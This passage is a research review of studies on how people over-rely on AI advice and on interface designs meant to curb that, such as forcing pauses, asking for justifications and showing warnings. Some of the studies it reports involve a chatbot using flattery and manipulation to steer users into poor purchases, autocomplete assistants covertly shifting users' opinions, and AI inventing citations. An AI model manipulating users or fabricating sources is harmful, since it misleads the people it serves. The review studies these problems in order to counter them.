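A forcing function assumes that people need a push to think. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that people accept wrong advice because checking it often isn't worth the effort. Dzindolet and colleagues had argued much the same about older machines. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought that in earlier experiments, including the one with meals, checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the problem without it. On this view, explanations should help more when they are easy to check and the problem is hard.

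They tested this with mazes on a computer screen. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one of them. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot study. Participants practised first and learned which of their answers were right, but nobody told them the AI's accuracy. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

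In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In large mazes, where finding the exit unaided was hard, it reduced overreliance. A written list of the route ("left, left, up") worked no better than no explanation. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted the wrong answer, although only 15 people tried this version.

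The researchers also varied the stakes, which Dzindolet and colleagues had not done. They paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and people over-relied less when the bonus was higher. In a final experiment, people valued explanations more when they were easier to follow and when the mazes were harder. Need for cognition made no detectable difference to how much the explanation helped in large mazes, though the researchers found some effect in medium ones in an exploratory analysis.

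Vasconcelos and colleagues regard forcing functions as another way to change how much effort it takes to accept or check advice. A 30-second wait makes accepting advice slower but doesn't make the explanation any easier to check. The maze results suggest that making checking easier might work better. But mazes are a very favourable case, because anyone can see that a line through a wall is wrong. An AI writing assistant could show a quotation beside its source, which would be nearly as easy to check, but there is nothing similar to show for a suggestion about tone.

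In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tried to combine explanation with forcing by leaving out part of the explanation, so that people would have to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested answer with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

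Across the two studies, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewest with full explanations. If people mainly needed to do more of the thinking themselves, partial explanations should have worked better than full ones. The result fits the idea that people check more when checking is easier. People with a high need for cognition also gained more from the explanations. The second study is close to real writing, but it covers the part where an experimenter can mark answers right or wrong.

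*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested whether requiring users to write a response adds anything to a timely warning. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other manipulative tactics to steer their decisions, in one case towards overpaying for a lower-rated hotel. People with no protection went along with the chatbot 71.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 53.7 per cent when a second AI system gave feedback on the manipulation as it happened. Requiring a written response as well produced no detectable further benefit.

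Each version had only 30 participants, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit. They also warn that a monitor like this adds a second layer of persuasion. People who received the feedback made different decisions, but didn't report noticing any more manipulation than people without it. The feedback may have steered them towards better choices without making them think more critically about the chatbot.

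### Advice that comes late or only on request

Buçinca and colleagues combined their three designs in the main analysis, so it is hard to separate the effect of asking for advice from the effect of deciding first. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of these two designs separately. People looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that judged 92.5 per cent of the pairs correctly. People knew that the model could be wrong, but not how often.

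In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for half of the pairs and could press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key only about 27 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy was much the same either way. When the AI was right, people did better if they saw its answer immediately. When it was wrong, they did slightly better if they had to press the key to see it, but that difference was not significant.

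People who asked for advice tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. Requiring people to ask before seeing advice therefore helped mainly by hiding some wrong answers from those who didn't ask, but it also hid many more right ones.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer. For half of the face pairs they also saw a similarity score, and for the rest they could ask for it. They asked about 13 per cent of the time, and were less likely to agree with the AI when they did. They seem to have asked when they already doubted its answer. Making people ask for the score didn't improve overall accuracy either.

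In the third experiment, each of 86 people judged some pairs alone, some with immediate AI advice, and some by deciding first and seeing the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. Both kinds of advice improved accuracy compared with working alone. The figures below convert the published percentages to counts per 1,000 pairs.

| Mistakes per 1,000 pairs | Immediate advice | Deciding first |
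|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's right answer | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | n/a | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but also increases disuse. Their first experiment supports at least the claim about disuse, but their third had mixed results. In the third, people who decided before seeing the advice rejected fewer right answers and accepted fewer wrong ones. However, they sometimes made the same mistake as the AI, and then saw nothing that might have made them reconsider. If those cases count, they ended up with the AI's wrong answer 28 times, compared with 21 for people who had immediate advice. The difference in total mistakes was not statistically significant.

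The researchers note that people followed the advice less often when they had decided first. But these people saw the advice only when it differed from their first decision, so we would expect them to follow it less often, and the lower rate is weak evidence of disuse.

The cases where the person and the AI disagreed are more informative, because they provide the two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. People switched to the AI's answer in 59 per cent of the cases where only the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 84 per cent of the cases where only they were right. Both rates were higher than in the hotel-review experiment. People judging faces apparently had some sense of when to concede. They were less confident, though, when they gave way to right advice than when they held out against wrong advice.

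The AI was wrong on only three pairs in every block of 40, so all the figures for wrong advice are imprecise. None of these later experiments repeated the meal task with its original three designs, so they don't show whether its results would replicate.

Forcing people to pause may backfire in some settings. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses slow, deliberate thinking as a possible way to reduce automation bias.

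### What the effect may depend on

Researchers have since tried forcing functions in writing tasks, but forcing has looked most promising in tasks with several features that writing often lacks.

People in these studies made one discrete choice. They picked an ingredient from a list or one of four exits, or answered "same" or "different". There was an obvious moment to interrupt them, and it was usually clear whether they had followed the AI. Adding a second choice to the meal task made the fall in overreliance statistically insignificant. Writing is less clear-cut, because a writer may accept half of a suggested sentence, change the verb and later delete the rest.

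The experimenters knew which suggestions were wrong, and therefore the AI's error rate, even if the participants didn't. That rate largely determines whether forcing a pause is worthwhile. Suppose people reacted to the pause as they did in the meal task, but with an AI that was wrong only 7.5 per cent of the time, like the face-recognition model. In 100 decisions, forcing a pause would gain one or two right answers and lose about five. People might well behave differently with a more accurate AI, but there would also be fewer mistakes for the pause to prevent. For most writing suggestions, nobody can calculate an error rate.

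Someone looking at a plate of food for 30 seconds can guess which ingredient has the most carbohydrate without the AI's help. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* criticises forcing functions for still being built around the machine's recommendation, and for only partly helping people think of other options. That limited help matters less when the options are already in a list. But a writer often pauses because no sentence has come to mind, and after waiting for the AI's suggestion may still have nothing to compare it with.

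Even a writer who does think of a sentence may not learn much from comparing it with the AI's, because both may be good. By contrast, when a person disagreed with the AI about a pair of faces, either the person or the AI was wrong.

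## Making writers question or justify a suggestion before accepting it

A pause gives writers time to judge a suggestion but doesn't require them to judge it. Some teachers therefore ask students to explain their decisions. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) mentions instructors in Australia whose students keep a "decision log", writing 50 to 75 words on why they adopted or rejected each piece of AI output.

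Research on learning gives some reason to expect that making writers question or justify a suggestion before accepting it will reduce misuse. Students who explain material to themselves while studying tend to do better on tests, partly because they notice gaps in what they know. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 people work on an academic concept and a logic puzzle with different versions of an AI assistant. People using a standard version thought they understood a lot but learned the least. A version based on self-explanation took more effort, but the people using it judged their own understanding most accurately.

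In two other experiments, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, and requiring chatbot users to write a response had no detectable effect beyond that of a warning about manipulation. But neither experiment asked people to justify accepting a particular piece of text.

### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

Tao and colleagues ran their experiment during a class in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal that took a side in a debate about teaching methods and explained how data could test their position. The drafts averaged about 360 words. (Nearly half of the students said they had used AI while drafting, mostly to improve the writing.)

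GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then produced eight suggestions for revising each proposal. The researchers designed four to be sound and four to be flawed, with one of each kind on each of four subjects.

| Subject | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Add accurate, relevant theory to support the hypothesis | Add an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references |
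| Data | Add useful detail about how the data will be collected | Add an irrelevant data source |
| Analysis | Make a feasible improvement to the analysis | Interpret the possible results in a logically incorrect way |
| Writing | Fix a real problem with clarity, organisation or grammar | Put the hypothesis after a long background section, which is wrong for a proposal |

One of the researchers checked 152 of the suggestions. All those meant to be flawed had the intended flaw, but five of those meant to be sound also had problems. One of the five was about a writing fault that the draft didn't have.

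Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 64 to do the same and write a brief reason for every decision. The instructors did not tell anyone to be critical of the suggestions.

### Fewer flawed suggestions, about as many sound ones

| | Choice only | Choice and reason |
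|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median decision time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median decision time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Requiring students to give reasons reduced misuse without a measurable increase in disuse. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions grew from 16 to 45 percentage points. If every decision that disagreed with the researchers' labels counts as a mistake, the average student made about 3.4 mistakes in eight decisions without giving reasons and 2.2 when giving them. Acceptance of each of the four flawed suggestions fell by a statistically significant amount.

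To test whether reasons improved discrimination, Tao and colleagues looked at the *interaction*, meaning whether requiring a reason affected flawed suggestions differently from sound ones. In their statistical model, it multiplied the odds of accepting a flawed suggestion by 0.27 and the odds of accepting a sound one by 1.49. The interaction is the ratio of these two numbers:

$$\frac{0.27}{1.49} \approx 0.18$$

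A ratio of 1 would mean that reasons had the same effect on both kinds. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 0.36, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (The model allows for some students being readier than others to accept anything, so its odds don't exactly match the percentages in the table.)

Acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but the rise was not significant. The confidence interval also includes a small fall, so the experiment can't rule out a little extra disuse. Even so, the result is much closer than the meal experiment's to the ideal of rejecting bad suggestions and keeping good ones.

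### Separate decisions did not stop people accepting everything

The researchers let a third group of 62 students accept all, some or none of the suggestions, to imitate tools with an "accept all" button. Twenty students, or 32 per cent, accepted all of them.

Tao and colleagues had expected separate decisions to make students more selective. But among those who had to decide on each suggestion without giving a reason, 31 per cent still accepted all eight. Accepting suggestions one at a time takes more clicks but doesn't necessarily require more thought. These students took a median of 53 seconds to read and decide on the whole list, or less than seven seconds per suggestion.

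When students had to give reasons for their decisions, the share who accepted everything fell to 16 per cent. The evidence for this fall is weaker than for the main result. The *p*-value was 0.068 for the comparison with students who made separate decisions without giving reasons, and 0.050 for the comparison with the accept-all group.

A fault in the third group's software also limits what the experiment can show about separate decisions. Students who chose to accept "some" suggestions could not select more than one. The researchers therefore know how many students accepted everything, but not how many flawed suggestions the others would have accepted. Separate decisions might have helped those other students, even though they did not help the ones who accepted everything.

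### Reasons that were barely reasons

The students' explanations were often weaker than their decisions. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often explained it with vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others applied a general rule without checking whether it fitted their proposal. One accepted the fabricated theory because "extra evidence always nice", and another thought an extra data source would make the results look more credible, though the source was irrelevant.

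Some students just repeated the AI's argument for a suggestion. This was especially common with the suggestion to move the hypothesis, which the AI said would improve flow and readability. Students cited these benefits without asking whether the new structure suited a proposal. When an interface displays an argument for each suggestion, hurried writers can copy it into the box.

The reasons students gave for rejecting suggestions could be just as lacking in detail. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for all four flawed suggestions. They may have thought carefully and seen no point in writing more, or they may have found a phrase that worked and kept using it.

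The fabricated theory is the clearest example of students making the right decision for an incomplete reason. Twenty-four students rejected the theory because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 of the 64 students mentioned that the theory or its references might be false. One of the 14 had tried to verify the theory and thought even the journal's name sounded invented.

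A student who asked why they would cite evidence against their own side was right to reject this suggestion, but the same reasoning would lead them to reject a sound suggestion to answer a counterargument. The experiment scored that student the same as one who noticed that the theory was invented, so acceptance rates can overstate how well people understood what was wrong with a suggestion.

### Reasoning, time or suspicion

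Tao and colleagues attribute the effect to requiring writers to state a reason. But they acknowledge that their design can't separate this requirement from the time and effort of writing, or from a hint that something is wrong. Having to justify eight decisions may well give writers that hint.

The researchers argue that suspicion alone would have made students reject more suggestions of every kind, which did not happen. This makes blanket suspicion unlikely, but mild suspicion could make people read more carefully and reject mainly the flawed suggestions. If so, telling students that some suggestions were bad might have worked as well as asking them for reasons.

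The decision times suggest that spending longer was not enough to make every student selective. Students who gave reasons but accepted all eight suggestions took about two minutes, as long as the more selective students who gave no reasons. However, the students who gave reasons spent part of that time typing them. The researchers propose a better control, in which students write something equally long without evaluating the suggestion.

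Half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so the acceptance rates don't indicate how much misuse happens in ordinary writing. Seeing four bad suggestions in a list of eight may also make students more alert than they would be if only one in fifty were bad.

The task was ungraded, so students had little incentive to write good reasons. A grade might make them try harder, but it might also encourage explanations that only sound thoughtful. The researchers did not assess whether the revised proposals were better than the originals, and they studied only one activity in one course. Nobody yet knows whether students would keep writing real reasons over many assignments.

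### Questions about the AI's plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried questions instead of written reasons. When given a long task, an AI system often lists its planned steps before producing a draft. A mistake in this plan can affect the whole text, so the plan may be a good place to look for problems.

The 214 participants, recruited online, each reviewed AI work on five writing tasks: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a reorganised set of council minutes and a news summary. For each task, they saw the source material, the AI's plan and a draft based on the plan. The researchers had planted errors in three of the plans. One contained an incorrect step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. These errors carried over into the drafts.

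After rating how ready the work was to use, people received one of four treatments:

- *Assumptions*: they chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI might have assumed, either from a list or in their own words.
- *What-if*: they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- *Both*: they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
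- *No question*: they clicked a button to proceed.

They then rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone wrote feedback accepting work that contained a planted error.

People who answered the assumptions question over-relied significantly less than those who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no question. The what-if question may therefore have made people worse at spotting errors, rather than the assumptions question making them better. The significance test also appears to have treated 285 judgements by 95 people as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

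The abstract nevertheless concludes that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", a stronger claim than these results support. It also reports that people found the what-if question more helpful, although their ratings of the two questions did not differ significantly. People rated the two questions together as most helpful.

Ghosh and colleagues also modelled accuracy (correctly recognising whether the work contained an error), accounting for differences between people and tasks. In this model, the four groups came out in exactly the opposite order.

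| | Assumptions | Both | No question | What-if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in the unadjusted results | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Accuracy in the adjusted model | 33% | 42% | 52% | 58% |

Taken at face value, the model is evidence against using the assumptions question, because people who answered it were less accurate than people who had no question. The two sets of results are plainly inconsistent, though the researchers describe them as consistent.

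A likely explanation is that someone reversed the coding of the outcome, so the percentages show how often people were wrong. Adjustment rarely reverses a ranking when the groups were already similar. The ranking of the tasks also reversed. People did worse on work that contained errors in the unadjusted results, but better on it in the model.

If the coding is reversed, the model supports the assumptions question. But the paper gives *p*-values of both 0.002 and 0.33 for the comparison with no question, and a correction for multiple comparisons would not explain such a large difference. Until the researchers clear this up, their experiment is poor evidence that either question reduces misuse.

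Interviews with 12 other people give a better idea of how such questions might help. One person had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking it. The assumptions question prompted them to go back to the plan, where they noticed that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source material. Several others reopened source material they had barely looked at. One preferred no question because the extra steps interrupted their thinking. However, the interviewees reviewed the same two pieces of work under each treatment, so they already knew the material when they saw the later questions.

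Tao's students had to justify every decision, while Ghosh's participants could examine a single step of a plan, sometimes by picking an answer from a list, without saying why the draft was acceptable. This may be why requiring reasons had a clearer effect. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and errors.

### Critiques beside the AI's suggestions

People may find it easier to question a suggestion if they are given an objection to it. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) proposes that AI systems show short critiques of their own output, extending the familiar disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. Tao's students all saw such a disclaimer, and when given no reasons, they still accepted 65 per cent of the flawed suggestions.

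In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested such critiques with 24 people. Participants shortlisted either charity grants or films, which took judgement but not writing. The AI suggested criteria, such as how specific a charity's proposal was. Half the participants also saw a critique beside each criterion, for instance that a detailed proposal does not guarantee success.

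The critiques had no significant effect on how much people's shortlists varied, how often they commented on or changed the criteria, or how much reflection they reported overall. Shortlists did vary more among people who saw critiques, as the researchers had hoped. But with 12 people in each group, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a large effect, so it doesn't show that critiques are useless.

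Unexpectedly, people who saw critiques agreed less strongly that they had considered that the AI could be wrong (an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the other group). They also agreed more strongly that the system "provides security". Drosos and colleagues suggest that people may have relied too much on the critiques. Someone who sees a list of objections may reasonably assume that the checking has been done. However, the researchers compared the groups on more than 30 questionnaire items, and a few would probably differ by chance.

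Participants' comments during the task were more favourable. After reading a critique, one participant decided that box-office takings measure a film's popularity better than its quality. Even critiques that participants thought irrelevant could make them work out what was relevant. Other participants ignored critiques that stated the obvious or gave them nothing to act on.

### Justification as part of a course

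An experiment lasting a few minutes can't show whether giving reasons becomes a habit. In *From tool to scaffold*, Alshehri, Lamouchi and colleagues (2026) followed 53 Saudi undergraduates through an 11-week course in academic English. One class of 31 learned to use AI for planning and revising. For each major assignment, they kept a log of their prompts, the AI's output, whether they accepted its suggestions, and why. The other class of 22 followed the same syllabus without structured use of AI.

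On a 20-point essay test, the class that used AI improved from 11.2 to 15.2, and the other class from 11.2 to 11.9. The class that used AI also gained about 33 points on a 100-point questionnaire about thinking critically with digital tools, while the other class's score did not change.

These gains are weak evidence about the effect of written reasons. The first class also had lessons in writing prompts, comparing drafts, checking sources and using AI responsibly, and any of these might have helped. The researchers compared two existing classes instead of assigning individual students at random, so a difference between the classes could have affected the results. In the questionnaire, students rated themselves on behaviour that only one class had spent weeks practising. Alshehri and colleagues consider the effects exceptionally large and treat them as an upper bound.

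The questionnaire scores in the class without AI also changed oddly little, by an average of 0.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.21. Because the scores are whole numbers, 21 of the 22 students must have got exactly the same total 11 weeks later, and the other must have gained one point. People seldom answer a 20-item questionnaire that consistently, which is another reason to distrust the size of the difference.

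### Knowing enough to spot a flaw

Asking for a reason makes people use what they know but doesn't give them new knowledge. Some of Tao's students rejected the invented theory because it contradicted what they already knew about how people learn. A student without that knowledge could have thought just as hard and still found the theory convincing. Tao and colleagues worry that asking for reasons will mostly help students who are already well prepared, much as Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing a pause would mostly help people who enjoy thinking. Tao and colleagues could not test this because the activity was anonymous and they had not measured what students knew beforehand.

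One pattern in the explanations fits their concern. Students who rejected the faulty interpretation of results usually identified the logical error, but most of those who rejected the invented theory did not mention that it might be false. The students were taking a data science course and probably knew more about analysing data than about theories of learning.

Errors that occur naturally can be harder to spot than planted ones. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. Some mistakes were easy to notice, such as marking €0.30 wrong when the correct answer was 30 cents. Others were false explanations in convincing language, which a student could recognise only if they already understood the statistics that the feedback was meant to teach.

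Experts can also miss an AI system's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29 per cent of the errors when the rating was two points off and 55 per cent when it was four points off. Even when they disagreed with the AI's rating, they rarely revised their own.

Writers can catch some flaws with a routine check that doesn't require knowing the literature, such as searching for a cited source. Alshehri's students learned to do this, and one described finding that the AI had invented a citation, deleting it and looking for a real study. An interface could prompt this check by asking "Have you found this source?" instead of "Why are you accepting this?". Searching for the source would not help writers catch the faulty interpretation of results, which they can recognise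 only by understanding the analysis.

Critiques might help different people than asking for reasons does, because critiques can supply missing knowledge. A participant in the shortlisting study who knew little about charities was glad to learn that new ones have had no time to build a track record. Another, who had more expertise, said the critiques only reflected what they already knew. These are only two people's remarks, but they suggest that critiques could help writers who have little to write when asked for reasons. The critique would have to be correct, and a novice would find that hard to judge too.

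### Planted errors and open-ended writing

Tao's experiment is closer to ordinary writing than the tasks with meals, mazes and faces, since students revised their own proposals and argued for their own positions. But the researchers scored how students reacted to planted flaws, and some of these were more clear-cut than others. An invented reference is always wrong, whereas a confident writer might have a good reason to put a hypothesis later than is conventional. Students who had to give reasons were less likely to accept either flaw, so the benefit may extend beyond facts to some judgements about what suits a text.

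The sound suggestions are harder to interpret because, as Tao and colleagues note, whether they help depends on the student's goals and preferences. They therefore analysed students' explanations only for the flawed suggestions. A student who rejected a sound suggestion may have been right to do so, which would not be disuse.

In an opinion essay, most suggestions are of this uncertain kind. Suppose again that someone writing about closing a city centre to cars accepts a suggested sentence about shopkeepers' losses. When asked why, they write "It's a good point". That is true and was probably their reason, but it doesn't address whether they would rather have written about something else. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed could have sincerely given much the same reason for most of the suggestions they accepted.

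Asking writers "How does this help you say what you want to say?" might work better in an essay than simply asking for a reason. Many of Tao's students judged the invented theory by whether it fitted their argument, which was a poor way to detect a fabrication but is a sensible way to check whether a suggestion says what the writer means. The question might also encourage one-sided writing, since students already left out opposing evidence because it didn't fit.

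Ghosh's experiment is less informative about a writer's own views, because the participants wrote only feedback. They reviewed plans and drafts that the AI had produced from other people's material, and most of the planted errors were failures to do the set task properly. Their work was more like an editor's or a manager's than that of someone trying to work out what they think.

*Critical Inker* (2026) describes a prototype that asks writers about the logic of their own argument, so it doesn't need to find an error in an AI suggestion. In early feedback, one user said the prototype "let me think for myself", but it sometimes asked about points users thought they had already covered. Its developers have not yet shown that it changes what people write or how much AI text they accept.

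Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *Material for Thought*, argue that creative writers shouldn't be given the job of judging AI output, because it directs their effort towards correctness when they should be exploring possibilities. They cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI generally did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created something showed gains. However, only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and a gain in performance doesn't show that the work expressed what its author wanted.

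Andersson and Elmqvist built a fiction-writing system called Loom to illustrate their alternative. The author invents characters, watches the AI play them, and interrupts with events such as a power cut when the story becomes too predictable. The author can also compare several versions of a scene and continue with the best. This approach may suit fiction much better than writing a reason for every sentence, but Andersson and Elmqvist have not tested whether it reduces misuse. An author could choose between versions as carelessly as the students who accepted all eight suggestions.

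## Warning writers and showing them the AI's influence

Some interfaces show writers a warning, a list of sources or a gauge beside the page, but still let them accept any suggestion as quickly as before. Designers of these features assume that writers take too much from the AI because they don't notice how much they are taking, and that they will correct themselves once they do. The first assumption has some support, since the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control and did not notice the assistant's influence. The second is more doubtful, because a writer might learn that an assistant is biased and still not know which sentences to change, or see no reason to change any.

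### Warning people about a biased assistant

Jakesch and colleagues' experiment on social media left open whether people would have resisted the one-sided assistant if they had known about it. Some of the same researchers, with Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, tested this in the second of two further experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

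In the first study, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. A second had an inline assistant using GPT-3.5, which offered about 24 words at a time. The researchers had instructed it to favour testing. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion on testing and on several unrelated topics, which were included to hide the study's purpose.

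People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information can't fully explain the shift. About 30 per cent of those with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too.

The second experiment tested the warnings. Researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 participants, who weeks later wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now using GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Participants' opinions shifted in the direction of its bias, while the control group's did not shift. Some people learned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others learned it immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift.

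Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work because similar ones had helped people resist misinformation. News reports describe the warning differently. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* likens it to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, but Mor Naaman, another of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that they told people the AI would be biased. This matters because someone looking for mistakes may find none in a one-sided argument. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News.

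Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations for the shift in opinion. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, they may infer their opinions from it, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The last could explain why a warning would fail, because knowing that an assistant favours one side doesn't supply the arguments for the other side that the writer would otherwise have thought of. But the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

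They also measured misuse only indirectly, through opinions. A warning could make people accept fewer suggestions without protecting their opinions, because the suggestions affected even people who accepted none.

Warnings of bias may work better when the AI is openly arguing with someone than when it offers inline suggestions, which look like the rest of the writer's own sentence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT, given three turns to talk people out of a misconception about economics, persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased. This resistance was closer to disuse than to good judgement. ChatGPT had been told to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to invent evidence, so people who resisted it were more likely to keep their misconception.

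### Warnings about errors that can be counted

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings on a task with right answers. People imagined they were doctors and classified 60 tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 50 of the samples correctly and mislabelled the other 10, which all had the same 60–40 split of colours. People then classified 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its error.

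In the first experiment, 175 students received different descriptions of the same AI. Those who read that 20 per cent of its recommendations were wrong copied its error 13 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those who read nothing about its accuracy. Those who read that 80 per cent were correct copied it 20 per cent of the time, which did not differ significantly from either group. Most of the warning's benefit came late in the experiment, because the uninformed students followed the AI more and more while those warned about errors stayed cautious.

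The second experiment replaced the percentage with a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The warning reduced the error rate on the misleading samples from about 30 to 17 per cent, but it barely helped when Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment with an extra group that had no AI.

| Errors on the misleading type of sample | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
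|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The researchers conclude that the warning still made people less likely to repeat the AI's error once they were working alone. At that stage, only the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for this benefit is weak.

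People's estimates of the AI's accuracy cast doubt on the idea that noticing errors leads to correcting them. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about errors guessed afterwards that the AI was wrong 22 per cent of the time. Their estimate was closer than any other group's to the true figure of 17 per cent, yet they followed the wrong recommendations most often. They evidently knew that the AI made mistakes but did not recognise, or did not act on, the particular ones in front of them.

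The warnings caused no visible disuse, since people did just as well on the samples that the AI labelled correctly. But the samples were so easy that someone who ignored the AI would still have got nearly all of them right, so this result was almost guaranteed. A writer who becomes wary of every suggestion may find the good ones harder to replace.

### Notices and expressions of doubt

Most AI users have seen a warning that AI can make mistakes. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) largely knew this already and rated such wording poorly, preferring direct advice such as "double-check for accuracy". But the wording people prefer is a poor guide to what they will do. Skitka's students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from their aid and followed the wrong ones just as often.

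Directly reminding people to check AI advice has helped in at least one task. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and answered again. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their problem.

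On the logic questions, the reminder made people better at telling good advice from bad, measured by how often they switched to right advice relative to wrong advice. With the jars, it only made them move less towards the advice in general. Perhaps this is because people can test an argument by rereading the question, but can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. Bo and colleagues also doubt that a fixed reminder would keep working, because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. Their participants answered only four questions.

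*The Transparency Trap* (2026) goes further and argues that disclaimers create overconfidence. But it is based on 52 mostly young and well-educated people who rated their own trust, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone had read the disclaimer.

An AI system can also express doubt about a particular answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, most of them with answers from an imaginary AI search engine that was right half the time. When some of the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

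The wording of a warning can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96 per cent of the time with "I am certain it's". A designer can therefore raise or lower reliance over a wide range by changing the phrase. But to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, expressions of doubt must appear mainly on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues attached them to right and wrong answers alike, so they didn't show people which answers to doubt. The phrases probably still helped because half the answers were wrong and people could look for better ones elsewhere. If a system is nearly always right, scattering the same phrases over its output would mostly put people off good answers.

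"I'm not sure" would be useful to writers before a date or a quotation, but it is hard to say what the system would be unsure of before an opinion about car-free city centres. Highlighting uncertain words has a similar problem. Bo and colleagues shaded words the model had given a low probability. On the logic questions, this made people less likely to switch to wrong advice, but it seemed to discourage them from taking right advice too. In ordinary prose, a word can have a low probability just because several others would do equally well, so the shading would mark "large" where the model might have written "big".

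### Giving people something to check

A system can also show where its answer came from. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Everyone saw AI answers, which came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

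| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
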